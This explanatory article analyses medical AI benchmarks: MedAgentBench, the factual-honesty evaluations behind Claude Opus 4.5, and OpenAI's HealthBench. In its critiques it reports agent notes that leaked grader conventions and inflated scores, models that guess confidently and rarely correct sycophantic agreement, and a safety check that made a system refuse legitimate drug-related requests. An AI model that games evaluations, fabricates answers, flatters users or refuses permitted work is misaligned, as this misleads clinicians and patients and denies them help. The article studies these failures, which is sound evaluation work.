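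The hospital context that comes with the instruction supplies nearly everything else. It includes the current date, the code for potassium results in this record system, and the codes for the drug and the follow-up test. It also gives the dosing rule, which is 10 mEq of potassium by mouth for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5. (The milliequivalent, or mEq, is a unit for the amount of a dissolved salt.)

Suppose the patient's latest level is 3.2. The agent first requests the patient's potassium results. The server returns them with their dates, and the agent has to pick the most recent one. It then works out the dose:

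(3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 = 30 mEq

In the second round, the model sends a medication order, which is structured text with separate fields for details such as the patient, drug code and dose. In the third it orders the blood test for 8 am, and in the fourth it finishes, with four rounds unused.

A program grades the agent by comparing its answers to questions with reference answers computed from the same records, and by applying a set of rules to the text of its orders. In this case, the agent must place one order for 30 mEq of the right drug for the right patient, and another for the right test at the right time. If the patient's level had been 4.1, the agent would have had to order nothing to pass.

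The benchmark gives no partial credit, and the grade doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that ordered 300 mEq instead of 30 would get the same zero as one that ordered the right dose but left out the blood test. Chen and colleagues also found that the original grader failed some correct answers because of their format. In their own agent's prompt, they specify that the number 10 is an acceptable answer but "10" in quotation marks is not.

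### The 2025 baseline

In Jiang and colleagues' first run of twelve models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored highest, at 69.67% overall. It scored 85.33% on the information tasks (128 of 150) but only 54.00% on the action tasks (81 of 150). A small open model from the French company Mistral scored lowest, at 4.00%.

Some of the other results listed by Stanford HAI suggest that the test measured more than clinical ability. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.00%, while the newer Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 18.00%. The newer model is unlikely to have been 44 points worse at finding a lab value or applying a dosing rule. The original agent program required each model to write its own web requests, which Chen and colleagues report were often malformed. Gemini 2.0 Pro probably lost most of its points that way.

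The baseline is now mainly of historical interest, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 dates from 2024 and the set-up limited even the models that did well on it.

### Limits of the design

The benchmark checks the orders an agent writes without sending them to the record server, so the patient's record doesn't change. This makes the test easy to repeat, because every model is tested on the same records and nobody has to reset them between tasks. Jonathan Chen, the benchmark's senior author, told Stanford HAI that the field needed "reproducible tasks that we can optimize toward".

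However, the test can't show whether an order would have worked. A real record system might reject an order with a missing field, or warn that the patient is already taking potassium, and the agent would have to respond. In *PhysicianBench*, a later and harder benchmark, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) criticise MedAgentBench for assessing the intent of an action without checking its effect on the record. Two of the original MedAgentBench researchers, including Chen, co-wrote *PhysicianBench*.

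By Chen and colleagues' count, 180 of the 300 tasks need one or two tool calls, and the rest, which make up four of the ten categories, need three or more. Liu and colleagues overstate slightly when they also object that most tasks are single steps, such as looking up one lab value or placing one order. But even the longer tasks are short compared with clinical work. An attentive clerk who had the dosing rule could do the potassium task, which is among the most complex in the benchmark.

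The dosing rule is arguably the most important limitation, because it means someone else has already made the clinical decision. A doctor who saw a potassium result of 3.2 would want to know why it was low, whether the patient could swallow tablets, and above all whether the kidneys were working, since failing kidneys can't get rid of extra potassium. The benchmark's rule has no exception for any of this. An agent that found the patient's kidney function was very poor and held the order for a doctor to review would fail the task, although many doctors would prefer that agent.

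Putting the rule in the prompt makes sense because hospitals have their own protocols and codes, and a model can't be expected to know Stanford's. Automatic grading also needs one correct dose, and without a rule several doses could be defensible. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a protocol accurately. Hospitals want software that can do this, but it is a much narrower skill than deciding what a patient needs.

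Chen and colleagues consider the instructions in both versions of the benchmark "overly explicit", since doctors tend to give short orders and expect others to fill in the gaps. But some of the instructions are ambiguous. In one category, the agent has to give the patient's last HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. The instructions don't cover patients who have never had the test. An agent that reads the condition literally and orders nothing for these patients fails, because the grader requires an order.

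The potassium instruction has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues' agent sometimes ordered the follow-up blood test for patients whose potassium was normal, because it took the last sentence to apply to everyone. They concede that a person could plausibly make the same mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, they write instead that the agent ordered the potassium itself regardless of the patient's level. Giving potassium to someone who doesn't need it can be dangerous, which makes that error more serious than an unnecessary blood test, but both get the same score.

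### Version 2

"Version 2" refers to both an improved agent program for the original tasks and a set of 300 new tasks. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in all their experiments.

They rewrote the agent's prompt so that the model had to plan before acting and saw examples of good and bad answers. They also gave it a tool for each of the nine functions. The model filled in fields such as the patient and the drug code, and the tool built the request. A calculator handled averages and doses, and another tool formatted the final answer. With these changes, GPT-4.1 completed 273 of the 300 original tasks (91.0%).

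None of this added medical knowledge, so the jump from 69.67% shows that the first scores depended partly on the agent program. It is hard to tell how much, because GPT-4.1 was also newer than the twelve models in the first study. Chen and colleagues had also studied the failures on the same 300 tasks before writing their prompt, and parts of it fit the test closely. For example, the potassium task has the form "if X, do Y, and also do Z", and the prompt includes the rule that in such instructions the condition normally applies to Z as well.

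They then added a memory. For up to five failed tasks in each category, they had a model write a note of one to three sentences based on the instruction, the agent's answer and the grader's verdict. The agent received all of these notes at the start of every later task. One note was an instruction to treat a missing HbA1c result as if it were more than a year old and order the test. The score rose to 98.0%, with every potassium and HbA1c task correct.

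The 98.0% measures performance with notes that passed on information about the grading, so it isn't a better measurement of the same ability. The prompt for writing the notes included an instruction to consider "what the evaluation function tests". Chen and colleagues describe the remaining tasks as held out for testing, but a held-out potassium task has the same wording as the one in the notes, with a different patient. The score may also include the tasks used to write the notes. They report 96.67% for the four most complex categories, which matches 116 of 120 tasks. Leaving out up to five tasks per category would give a smaller total, and none of the possible totals can produce that percentage.

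The memory makes more sense as a model of how a hospital might use an agent. Chen and colleagues compare it to a new employee who learns from corrections, and new employees do have to learn local conventions. They also noticed that the HbA1c note alone stopped the agent from ordering unnecessary follow-up tests in the potassium task. They take this as a sign that the agent had picked up the general style of the instructions. It may have, but this is one observation with one model, and small changes to a prompt often have unintended effects.

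The 300 new tasks provide the cleaner result because Eric Chen had no prior knowledge of them and ran the agent without adjusting it. OpenAI's o3 model drafted candidate tasks from the full records of two patients. Kameron Black, a physician who had also worked on the original benchmark, picked the ten most clinically relevant, and another member of the team made 30 variations of each. GPT-4.1 completed 266 of the 300, or 88.67%. That is 2.3 points below its score on the original tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

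In one new category, the agent must check that every patient on an opioid also has a prescription for naloxone, which reverses an overdose. In another, it looks for urinary catheters that have been in place for more than 48 hours and orders their removal. These tasks are more interesting than most of the originals, though the prompt still supplies the drug names, codes and protocols.

The failures on the new tasks were quite varied:

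- The agent found duplicate orders for heparin, a blood thinner, but didn't know how to cancel the older one. In this system, cancelling means submitting the same order again with the status "cancelled".
- It cancelled one order for the nausea drug ondansetron and missed another, because the second had no drug code and named the drug only in free text.
- It correctly found no heart-rate readings for two time periods and answered −1 when the grader wanted −1 twice.

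Only the ondansetron failure would clearly worry a doctor, because the task was to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The heart-rate answer was essentially correct.

The 88.67% calls for some caution because Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 tasks required an order. The 30 variations of each task use randomly chosen patients, and most patients don't have a kidney tumour, an old catheter or an opioid prescription. For many of them the right response may be to do nothing, so it isn't clear how well an agent would score if it looked up the right data but never ordered anything.

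### Which version Anthropic used

Anthropic didn't say. The note under its chart describes the test only as "Medical agent task completion (Stanford)".

Version 2 was already available when Claude for Healthcare launched, as Chen, Postelnik and Black (2025) had published a poster about it, also titled *MedAgentBench v2*, about two months earlier, on 15 November 2025. Both versions have 300 tasks, so the number of tasks doesn't identify the version. Other researchers also use the names loosely. *Medmarks* has an entry headed "MedAgentBench v2" that cites the original paper and mostly describes the original tasks.

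Anthropic most likely ran the original 300 tasks with its own agent program. The benchmark's name appears without a version number, which suggests the original tasks, and Opus 4.5's native tools were probably much like the structured ones in version 2. It is less clear what else Anthropic's prompt contained. A few sentences about how to handle a missing HbA1c result or when to order the follow-up potassium test could raise the score by several points.

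The 22.6-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Opus 4.5 is therefore not due only to improvements in Claude. Still, Opus 4.5 had 23 failures and Sonnet had 91, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

### What 92.3% means

If the 92.3% comes from a single run, Opus 4.5 failed 23 of the 300 tasks, and the three-point margin of error gives a range of roughly 89% to 95%. Chen and colleagues write that agents need to be more than 95% accurate to keep patients safe, and Opus 4.5's score falls just short of that. They don't explain where the threshold comes from, and it should presumably be higher for prescriptions than for looking up a patient's age.

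The three-point margin applies only to tasks of the same ten kinds. For other kinds of record tasks, the sample is effectively the ten categories, and the uncertainty depends on how the failures were spread across them. With two or three failures in each category, the standard error would still be under two points. If all 23 failures were in one category, Opus 4.5 would have completed 7 of that category's 30 tasks and every task in the other nine. The standard error across categories would then be nearly eight points, and a hospital could not tell in advance whether performance on a new type of task would be excellent, useless or somewhere in between.

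Anthropic published no breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these is closer to the truth. Nor can they tell how many failures were wrong answers and how many were wrong orders, or whether any of the orders could have hurt a patient. Black told Stanford HAI that before hospitals use such agents, "we need to know how often and what type of errors are made". The 92.3% score shows only how often errors occurred on these tasks.

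Some of the 23 failures were probably due to wording or format. When GPT-4.1 received the notes about its past mistakes, its failures fell from 27 to 6, which suggests that most of the original ones came from not knowing the grader's conventions. If Opus 4.5 had no such help, its score may be close to the most an agent can get without knowing those conventions. That would suggest it is good at searching records and filling in orders. It would also mean that the benchmark can measure little further improvement in the best models.

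Repeating the test would be cheap. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 cost an average of 1.4 to 6.7 cents per task, depending on the category, so running it on all 300 tasks would cost about nine dollars. Opus 4.5 is more expensive and reasons at greater length, but the cost would hardly have kept Anthropic from reporting several runs or the results for each category.

### Scores of later models

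*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) has the most useful comparison so far, because the researchers ran several companies' models with the same tools. They work for Actava AI, and Cura 1T is the company's medical model, which they built by further training Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Original Stanford agent | 69.7% |
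| GPT-4.1 | Version 2 agent | 91.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Version 2 agent with memory | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Version 2 agent, new tasks | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's tools, extended thinking | 92.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Actava's tools | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Actava's tools | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Actava's tools | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Actava's tools | 93.7% |
| Cura 1T | Actava's tools | 94.0% |

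Only the last five rows allow a fair comparison of models, and even there the top scores differ very little. Cura 1T, which Actava advertises as having the highest score on the benchmark, completed 282 tasks to Opus 4.8's 281. Opus 4.8 completed four more tasks than Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 half a year earlier. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4.1 but scored lower than GPT-4.1 had with the version 2 agent. By mid-2026 the benchmark was close to saturation, with the best models all scoring too high for it to separate them.

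According to Actava, Kimi-K2.6's remaining failures were often cases where it chose the right clinical action but wrote the order incorrectly, with a required field missing or a wrong code. Actava trained it on synthetic examples of the same kinds of orders for other patients, and its score rose from 84.7% to 94.3% after one round and to 96.7% after a second. The test program had been using the wrong prompt, and correcting that brought the score to 97.3%.

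The 97.3% came from a version that Actava trained only for this kind of task. Actava says the released model scored lower, at 94.0%, because it also had to do well on other medical tests. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, may also have contributed, because Actava set it lower for at least some development runs than for the final comparison. A 12-point gain from practice with order forms is weak evidence that the model became better at judging what to order.

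## The honesty evaluations

Opus 4.5 gave more correct answers on Anthropic's honesty evaluations, which Anthropic presented as progress on factual hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up and states as fact. The announcement gave no scores for this, but Anthropic cited pages 48 and 49 of the system card, which cover three sets of factual questions.

More correct answers don't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations, and the difference matters in medicine. A doctor can look up a dose after getting "I don't know" from a model, but may prescribe the wrong dose if the model gives it confidently.

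### The three question sets

100Q-Hard is an internal Anthropic set, which Anthropic describes only as "niche, human-written questions". Outsiders can't tell whether any of them are medical.

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 general-knowledge questions, including one about an Algerian painter's birth date and one about which famous drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California. Haas, Yona and colleagues selected the questions from the 4,326 in SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, and describe the process in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They removed near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about when various Colombian towns were founded) and corrected wrong reference answers. When choosing between questions, they favoured ones that three leading models had all got wrong. Models therefore fail far more often on this set than they would on everyday questions.

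AA-Omniscience is the only one of the three with a section on health. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including Health, Law and Software Engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and each has a short, exact answer. One example is how many arteries cross the brim of a man's pelvis into the lower part. The model being tested gets no tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

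Anthropic reported one overall result for AA-Omniscience, with no separate figure for Health. It probably ran only the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has published, because Artificial Analysis keeps the rest private to stop developers from training on them. Jackson and colleagues warn that the public set is too small to give reliable results for a single domain, so a Health score from Anthropic's run might not have meant much.

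### What Anthropic counted and found

Anthropic used older Claude models to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. Questions that Opus 4.5 declined to answer counted as unsure. Answers such as a name or a date leave little room for favouritism, though it would be a concern with long answers. Opus 4.5 could use up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, a quarter of its limit in the medical tests.

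| Question set | Correct answers, compared with earlier Claude models | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | More | About the same |
| SimpleQA Verified | 11 points more | More |
| AA-Omniscience | 8.2 points more | About the same |

The gains on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience depended on extended thinking. Opus 4.5 without extended thinking got about as many answers right as its predecessor, Opus 4.1, did with it. Extended thinking also made Opus 4.5 decline fewer questions on both benchmarks.

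Anthropic's statement about correct answers is accurate, but Opus 4.5 didn't give fewer wrong answers on any of the three sets, and on one it gave more. These results only weakly support the claim of "progress" on hallucinations. Anthropic is more candid in the system card than in the announcement, writing that it is "still far from removing factual hallucinations" when the model has no external tools.

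### How a model can gain correct answers and false ones together

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its successor gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines only 5. The developer can truthfully advertise ten more correct answers, although the new model also makes 15 more false statements. Whether it looks better or worse depends on the measure:

| Measure | Old model | New model |
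|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong answers out of answers given | 29% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 87.5% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 30 | 25 |
| F1 score | 59 | 62 |

The hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues define it, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right:

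hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted it didn't know. The old model gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, a rate of 40%. The new model gave wrong answers to 35 of 40, or 87.5%. AA-Omniscience's main measure is the Omniscience Index, a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

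The main measure of SimpleQA Verified is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean, a type of average, of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In this example, the F1 score rises while the net score falls, so whether the new model moves up or down a leaderboard would depend on which score the leaderboard uses.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, a guess with probability *q* of being right has an expected value of *q* − *k*(1 − *q*), so guessing is better than not answering only when *q* is greater than *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). The net score sets *k* at 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The new model's net score fell because only ten of its 25 extra answers, or 40%, were right. If a wrong drug dose does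 nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 90% sure before answering.

Plain accuracy sets *k* at zero, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Jackson and colleagues think this is one cause of hallucinations, because developers train their models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Artificial Analysis's figures for Opus 4.5

Artificial Analysis ran its own test when Opus 4.5 came out. Its *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports 43% accuracy, a 58% hallucination rate and a net score of 10. For Opus 4.1, Jackson and colleagues report 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports a 48% hallucination rate.

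The number of wrong answers follows from these figures. Opus 4.5 failed to answer 57 of every 100 questions correctly, and 58% of 57 is 33. The same calculation works for the other models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 58% | 43% |
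| Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |

Compared with Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 got seven more questions right per hundred and about two more wrong. Its hallucination rate rose by ten points because it declined less often when it didn't know, but when it did answer, it was slightly more likely to be right. On these rounded figures, Opus 4.5 is the better model unless a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. That makes it an easy choice for trivia, but Opus 4.1's greater caution might well make it the better model for drug doses.

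The hallucination rate can't be read alone. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of any model in the first round of tests, yet more than half of its answers were wrong because its knowledge was so limited. Jackson and colleagues still suggest that such models may suit systems with search tools, where a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look the fact up. This applies to Claude for Healthcare, which can search PubMed, but nothing would prompt a search if the model were confident in a wrong answer.

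Anthropic's charts show a better net score than Artificial Analysis found. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the model's net scores as 16 on AA-Omniscience and 8 on SimpleQA Verified, and considers the SimpleQA score by far the best of the Claude models shown. The gap between Anthropic's 16 and Artificial Analysis's 10 could come from the different grading models. It could also be chance if Anthropic used the 600 public questions, since the margin of error on a net score would then be about seven points. Mowshowitz was unhappy with the model's tendency to guess, and compared it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also had broad knowledge and made up answers when it lacked the facts.

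### False premises

The strongest honesty result in the system card is on pages that the announcement's footnote doesn't cite. Anthropic tested whether Claude would go along with questions about things that don't exist, such as "the Martinez-Singh hypothesis of atoll succession". It asked the model directly whether the thing was real, then asked another question that assumed it was. Anthropic counted the model as dishonest if it recognised the thing as fictional when asked directly but treated it as real in the other answer.

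Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of dishonesty of the Claude models compared, and Anthropic wrote that it was close to saturating the test. This kind of honesty would be useful in a health app, where a patient might ask how to manage the side effects of a drug combination that no doctor would prescribe. However, a model that accepts the false premise both times also passes because its answers are consistent, so the test misses this kind of factual error.

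Opus 4.5 did much worse when it had to contradict itself. In another system card test, described by Mowshowitz, Anthropic had the model continue real conversations in which Claude had already agreed with the user too readily. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. These conversations resemble one in which a patient has spent an hour persuading a chatbot of a self-diagnosis.

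### How much this says about medicine

The factual tests are fairly weak evidence about medical hallucinations because most of the questions aren't medical, and good results in other fields may not carry over to health. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.1 had the best net score overall and led in law, software and the humanities, but xAI's Grok 4 did best on Health.

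The short-answer format is a bigger problem. A model that answers with one name or number can make only one mistake, but a summary of a patient's history contains dozens of statements, and a reader may miss a false one among many true ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI's paper on the original SimpleQA, leaves open whether models that improve on short questions also become more accurate in long answers.

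These sets also test only recall. Many errors in clinical software would involve a document given to the model. In the MedCalc-Bench answer key, for example, GPT-4 mistook a patient's haemoglobin for albumin. A model could answer every question in AA-Omniscience correctly and still report a blood test that the patient never had. To measure such errors, researchers have to compare each of the model's statements with the patient's record.

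### Later Claude models

In 2026, Anthropic began to put more weight on wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the net score as the main measure. Mythos Preview got 60.1% of 100Q-Hard right, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure on 12.9% and wrong on the other 27%, so even the stronger model gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

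The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 4.8's rate must therefore have been about 36%, well below Opus 4.5's 58%. Anthropic had made its models more likely to admit when they didn't know an answer, but Opus 5 lost much of that gain.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, removing the public questions and those that had become too easy, and revising ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It reports that the new set has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

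On the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest, guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it a net score of 48. Together, these figures imply the following results per 100 questions, shown beside those of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score:

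| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Opus 5.5 gave about half as many wrong answers as Opus 4.5 had a year earlier, 17 per hundred instead of 33, on a set that is harder for most models. Its hallucination rate was only eight points lower, which understates the improvement. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge, which left Opus 5.5 fewer questions to guess at.

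The comparison with Gemini 4 Carbon resembles the invented example above. Out of every hundred questions, Opus 5.5 gets about seven more right than Carbon and about 13 more wrong. On this evidence alone, a hospital should prefer Carbon unless it thinks a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good. It would need to see the Health results before deciding, since the models could rank differently in that domain.

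## How OpenAI's HealthBench differs

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to grade written replies to health questions. Every task in MedCalc-Bench and MedAgentBench has a result that a program can check, such as a number or a drug order, but most health questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer. A good reply to someone with chest pain could take many forms, and a reply could be accurate in every sentence yet leave out the advice to call an ambulance.

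### How HealthBench grades a reply

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 health conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The user is either a patient or a health professional. Each conversation stops after a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. The test ends there, so if the model asks the user a question, it never gets an answer.

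Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria and the points attached to each. A reply earns points for things it should contain and loses points for things it should avoid. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria across seven themes, including emergency referrals and asking for missing context. Rubrics vary a lot in length. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 AI summaries that Google's search engine produced in response to HealthBench questions. It used between 2 and 48 criteria per summary, with a median of 12, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

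HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a model grader, an AI model that checks whether a reply meets each criterion, one at a time. The score for a conversation is the points the reply earned, minus any penalties, divided by all the positive points available.

Suppose a user writes that his 68-year-old father has had a tight chest for an hour, and asks whether an antacid would help. An invented rubric might look like this:

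| Criterion | Points | Does the reply do this? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Explains that a heart attack can feel like indigestion | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Asks about sweating, breathlessness and arm pain | +4 | No | 0 |
| Advises against driving to hospital | +4 | No | 0 |
| Claims that relief from an antacid rules out a heart attack | −4 | Yes | −4 |

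The reply earned 12 of the 20 positive points and lost four:

(12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

This reply gives the most important advice but also makes a false statement that could keep the father at home. A second reply that earned eight points and made no false statement would also score 40%, so a dangerous reply and an incomplete one can get the same score. A mistake also lowers the score less when the rubric has more positive points. Losing four points lowers the score by 20 percentage points here, but would lower it by 8 on a rubric with 50 positive points.

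A reply can score below zero if its penalties exceed its points. Only the average over all conversations has a floor of zero.

HealthBench also has two narrower versions. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI published these results for some of its own models:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
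|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |

GPT-4o's 0.0% on HealthBench Hard probably means that its penalties outweighed its points. o3 beat GPT-4o by almost 28 points on the full test, but by only four on HealthBench Consensus. Readers can't tell whether a HealthBench score of 60% is good or poor unless they know which version was used.

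### What OpenAI cited in January 2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, four days before Anthropic's launch. ChatGPT Health is a separate space in ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. It named HealthBench as the test it uses to evaluate the model behind the product, but gave no score.

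On 8 January the company launched OpenAI for Healthcare, which offers hospitals a secure version of ChatGPT and lets software companies build on its models. OpenAI (2026) supported this product with three kinds of evidence:

- Its GPT-5.2 models scored higher than other models on part of HealthBench Consensus.
- GPT-5.2 beat human baselines in every healthcare role in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work tasks.
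- In a study with Penda Health, a system built on OpenAI's models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in routine primary care.

The last of these comes from actual care, and Anthropic's announcement had nothing comparable for Opus 4.5.

The HealthBench claim is harder to assess. Pennic (2026), in *The GPT-5 Era*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro among the models that GPT-5.2 beat. But OpenAI used only "a subset of challenging health professional workflows" from Consensus, and the text of its announcement doesn't give the scores or explain how it chose the subset. OpenAI's older models scored around 90% on all of Consensus, so using a harder subset was a sensible way to separate newer ones. But it also let OpenAI choose which conversations to include, and outsiders can't rule out that a different subset would have put another model first.

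OpenAI warned readers that the scores "should not be interpreted as percentage accuracy". The same applies to any rubric score, as the 40% in the example above shows.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for medical professionals. The test has 525 tasks from physicians' real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, describes how OpenAI chose the tasks.

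A group of 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed to HealthBench. Some of the conversations came from their routine clinical, academic and research work. In others, about a third of the final set, the physicians tried to make the model fail (red teaming). The physician who held the conversation wrote the rubric and rated the model's reply from 1 to 7. A second physician checked the conversation for realism and the rubric for quality, and a final round settled ambiguities.

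This produced 15,079 candidates. OpenAI then picked the 525 so that difficult cases were about 3.5 times as common as among the candidates. OpenMFM points out that scores on the benchmark are therefore lower than a model would get on a typical day's questions.

Almost half the tasks (256) are consultations about diagnosis or treatment. Another 142 involve writing, such as notes, summaries and messages to patients, and 78 involve medical research. The remaining 49 fall outside these groups.

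Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which built a medical system and tested it on HealthBench Professional. Their paper, *MDIA* (2026), gives an example of the kind of error the system has to catch. The model has to translate advice for a patient with diarrhoea and a fever of 38.5 °C, and the advice recommends loperamide, an anti-diarrhoea drug that such a patient shouldn't take. A faithful translation would pass on the mistake, so the model should refuse or add a warning.

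They also found that extending their drug-safety check from prescriptions and similar documents to every kind of task lowered their score by 13.8 points on a sample of 50. The system had begun to refuse legitimate requests that merely mentioned a drug.

#### The adjustment for length

A long reply can collect points by mentioning everything a rubric might contain. HealthBench Professional counters this by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which is roughly 300 words. A reply of 3,500 characters with a raw score of 60 would lose 4.4 points:

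60 − 1.47 × (3,500 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 55.6

OpenAI seems to have set the penalty rate well for its own model. When it changed GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium, replies grew by about 1,300 characters and scored 3.9 points higher before the penalty. The penalty for 1,300 extra characters is up to 3.8 points, enough to cancel almost all of the gain.

#### The published results

OpenAI also asked physicians to do the tasks. Each had relevant specialist training, unlimited time and internet access, but no AI tools. The overall scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the scores by type of task come from OpenMFM.

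| Type of task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 59.0 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Consultations | 51.0 | About 51 | Not given | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | Not given | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | Not given | 56.3 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4, so its 10.9-point lead over that model must come from what OpenAI added to it. Almost three quarters of the lead comes from writing tasks. These make up 27% of the tasks, and the product scored 29.5 points higher on them, which adds eight points to the overall score. On consultations, the largest group, the product did no better than the plain model.

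The physicians' score of 32.1 for writing is odd, since doctors write notes and messages every day. One explanation is that the rubrics reward more complete answers than doctors aim to write. A doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, and would lose points for it. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI released the first HealthBench, it acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. Writing also contributes more than half of the product's 15.3-point lead over physicians. Its much smaller lead in consultations, 8.3 points, is better evidence that its answers were clinically stronger.

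On typical routine cases, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians scored 55.7, but on difficult routine cases their scores did not clearly differ.

Claude Opus 4.7 finished 1.1 points behind GPT-5.4, which is too little to separate them because Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points for their own system's score on the same 525 tasks. The gap is also smaller than the effect of reasoning effort. OpenMFM reports that GPT-5.4 gained between 5.6 and 7.3 points when OpenAI raised this setting from lowest to highest.

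#### How much of the conversation the model sees

In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user sends more than one message. For example, someone might ask what the FODMAP diet is (a diet for irritable bowel syndrome) and then ask for a table of permitted foods. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, OpenAI's public testing code gives the model only the last message. A model that sees a request for a table without the topic is unlikely to do well on a rubric that covers the full conversation.

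When they gave their unchanged system the full conversation instead, its score rose from 61.0 to 66.0. This affected only 22% of the tasks, so the scores on those tasks must have risen by about 23 points on average. OpenAI hasn't documented which method it used for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Two Professional scores are comparable only if both testers handled these conversations the same way.

### Claude's scores

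Anthropic's January announcement did not include a HealthBench score for Opus 4.5. The main public evidence of how Opus 4.5 did on the test was therefore the comparison in launch material from OpenAI, a competitor.

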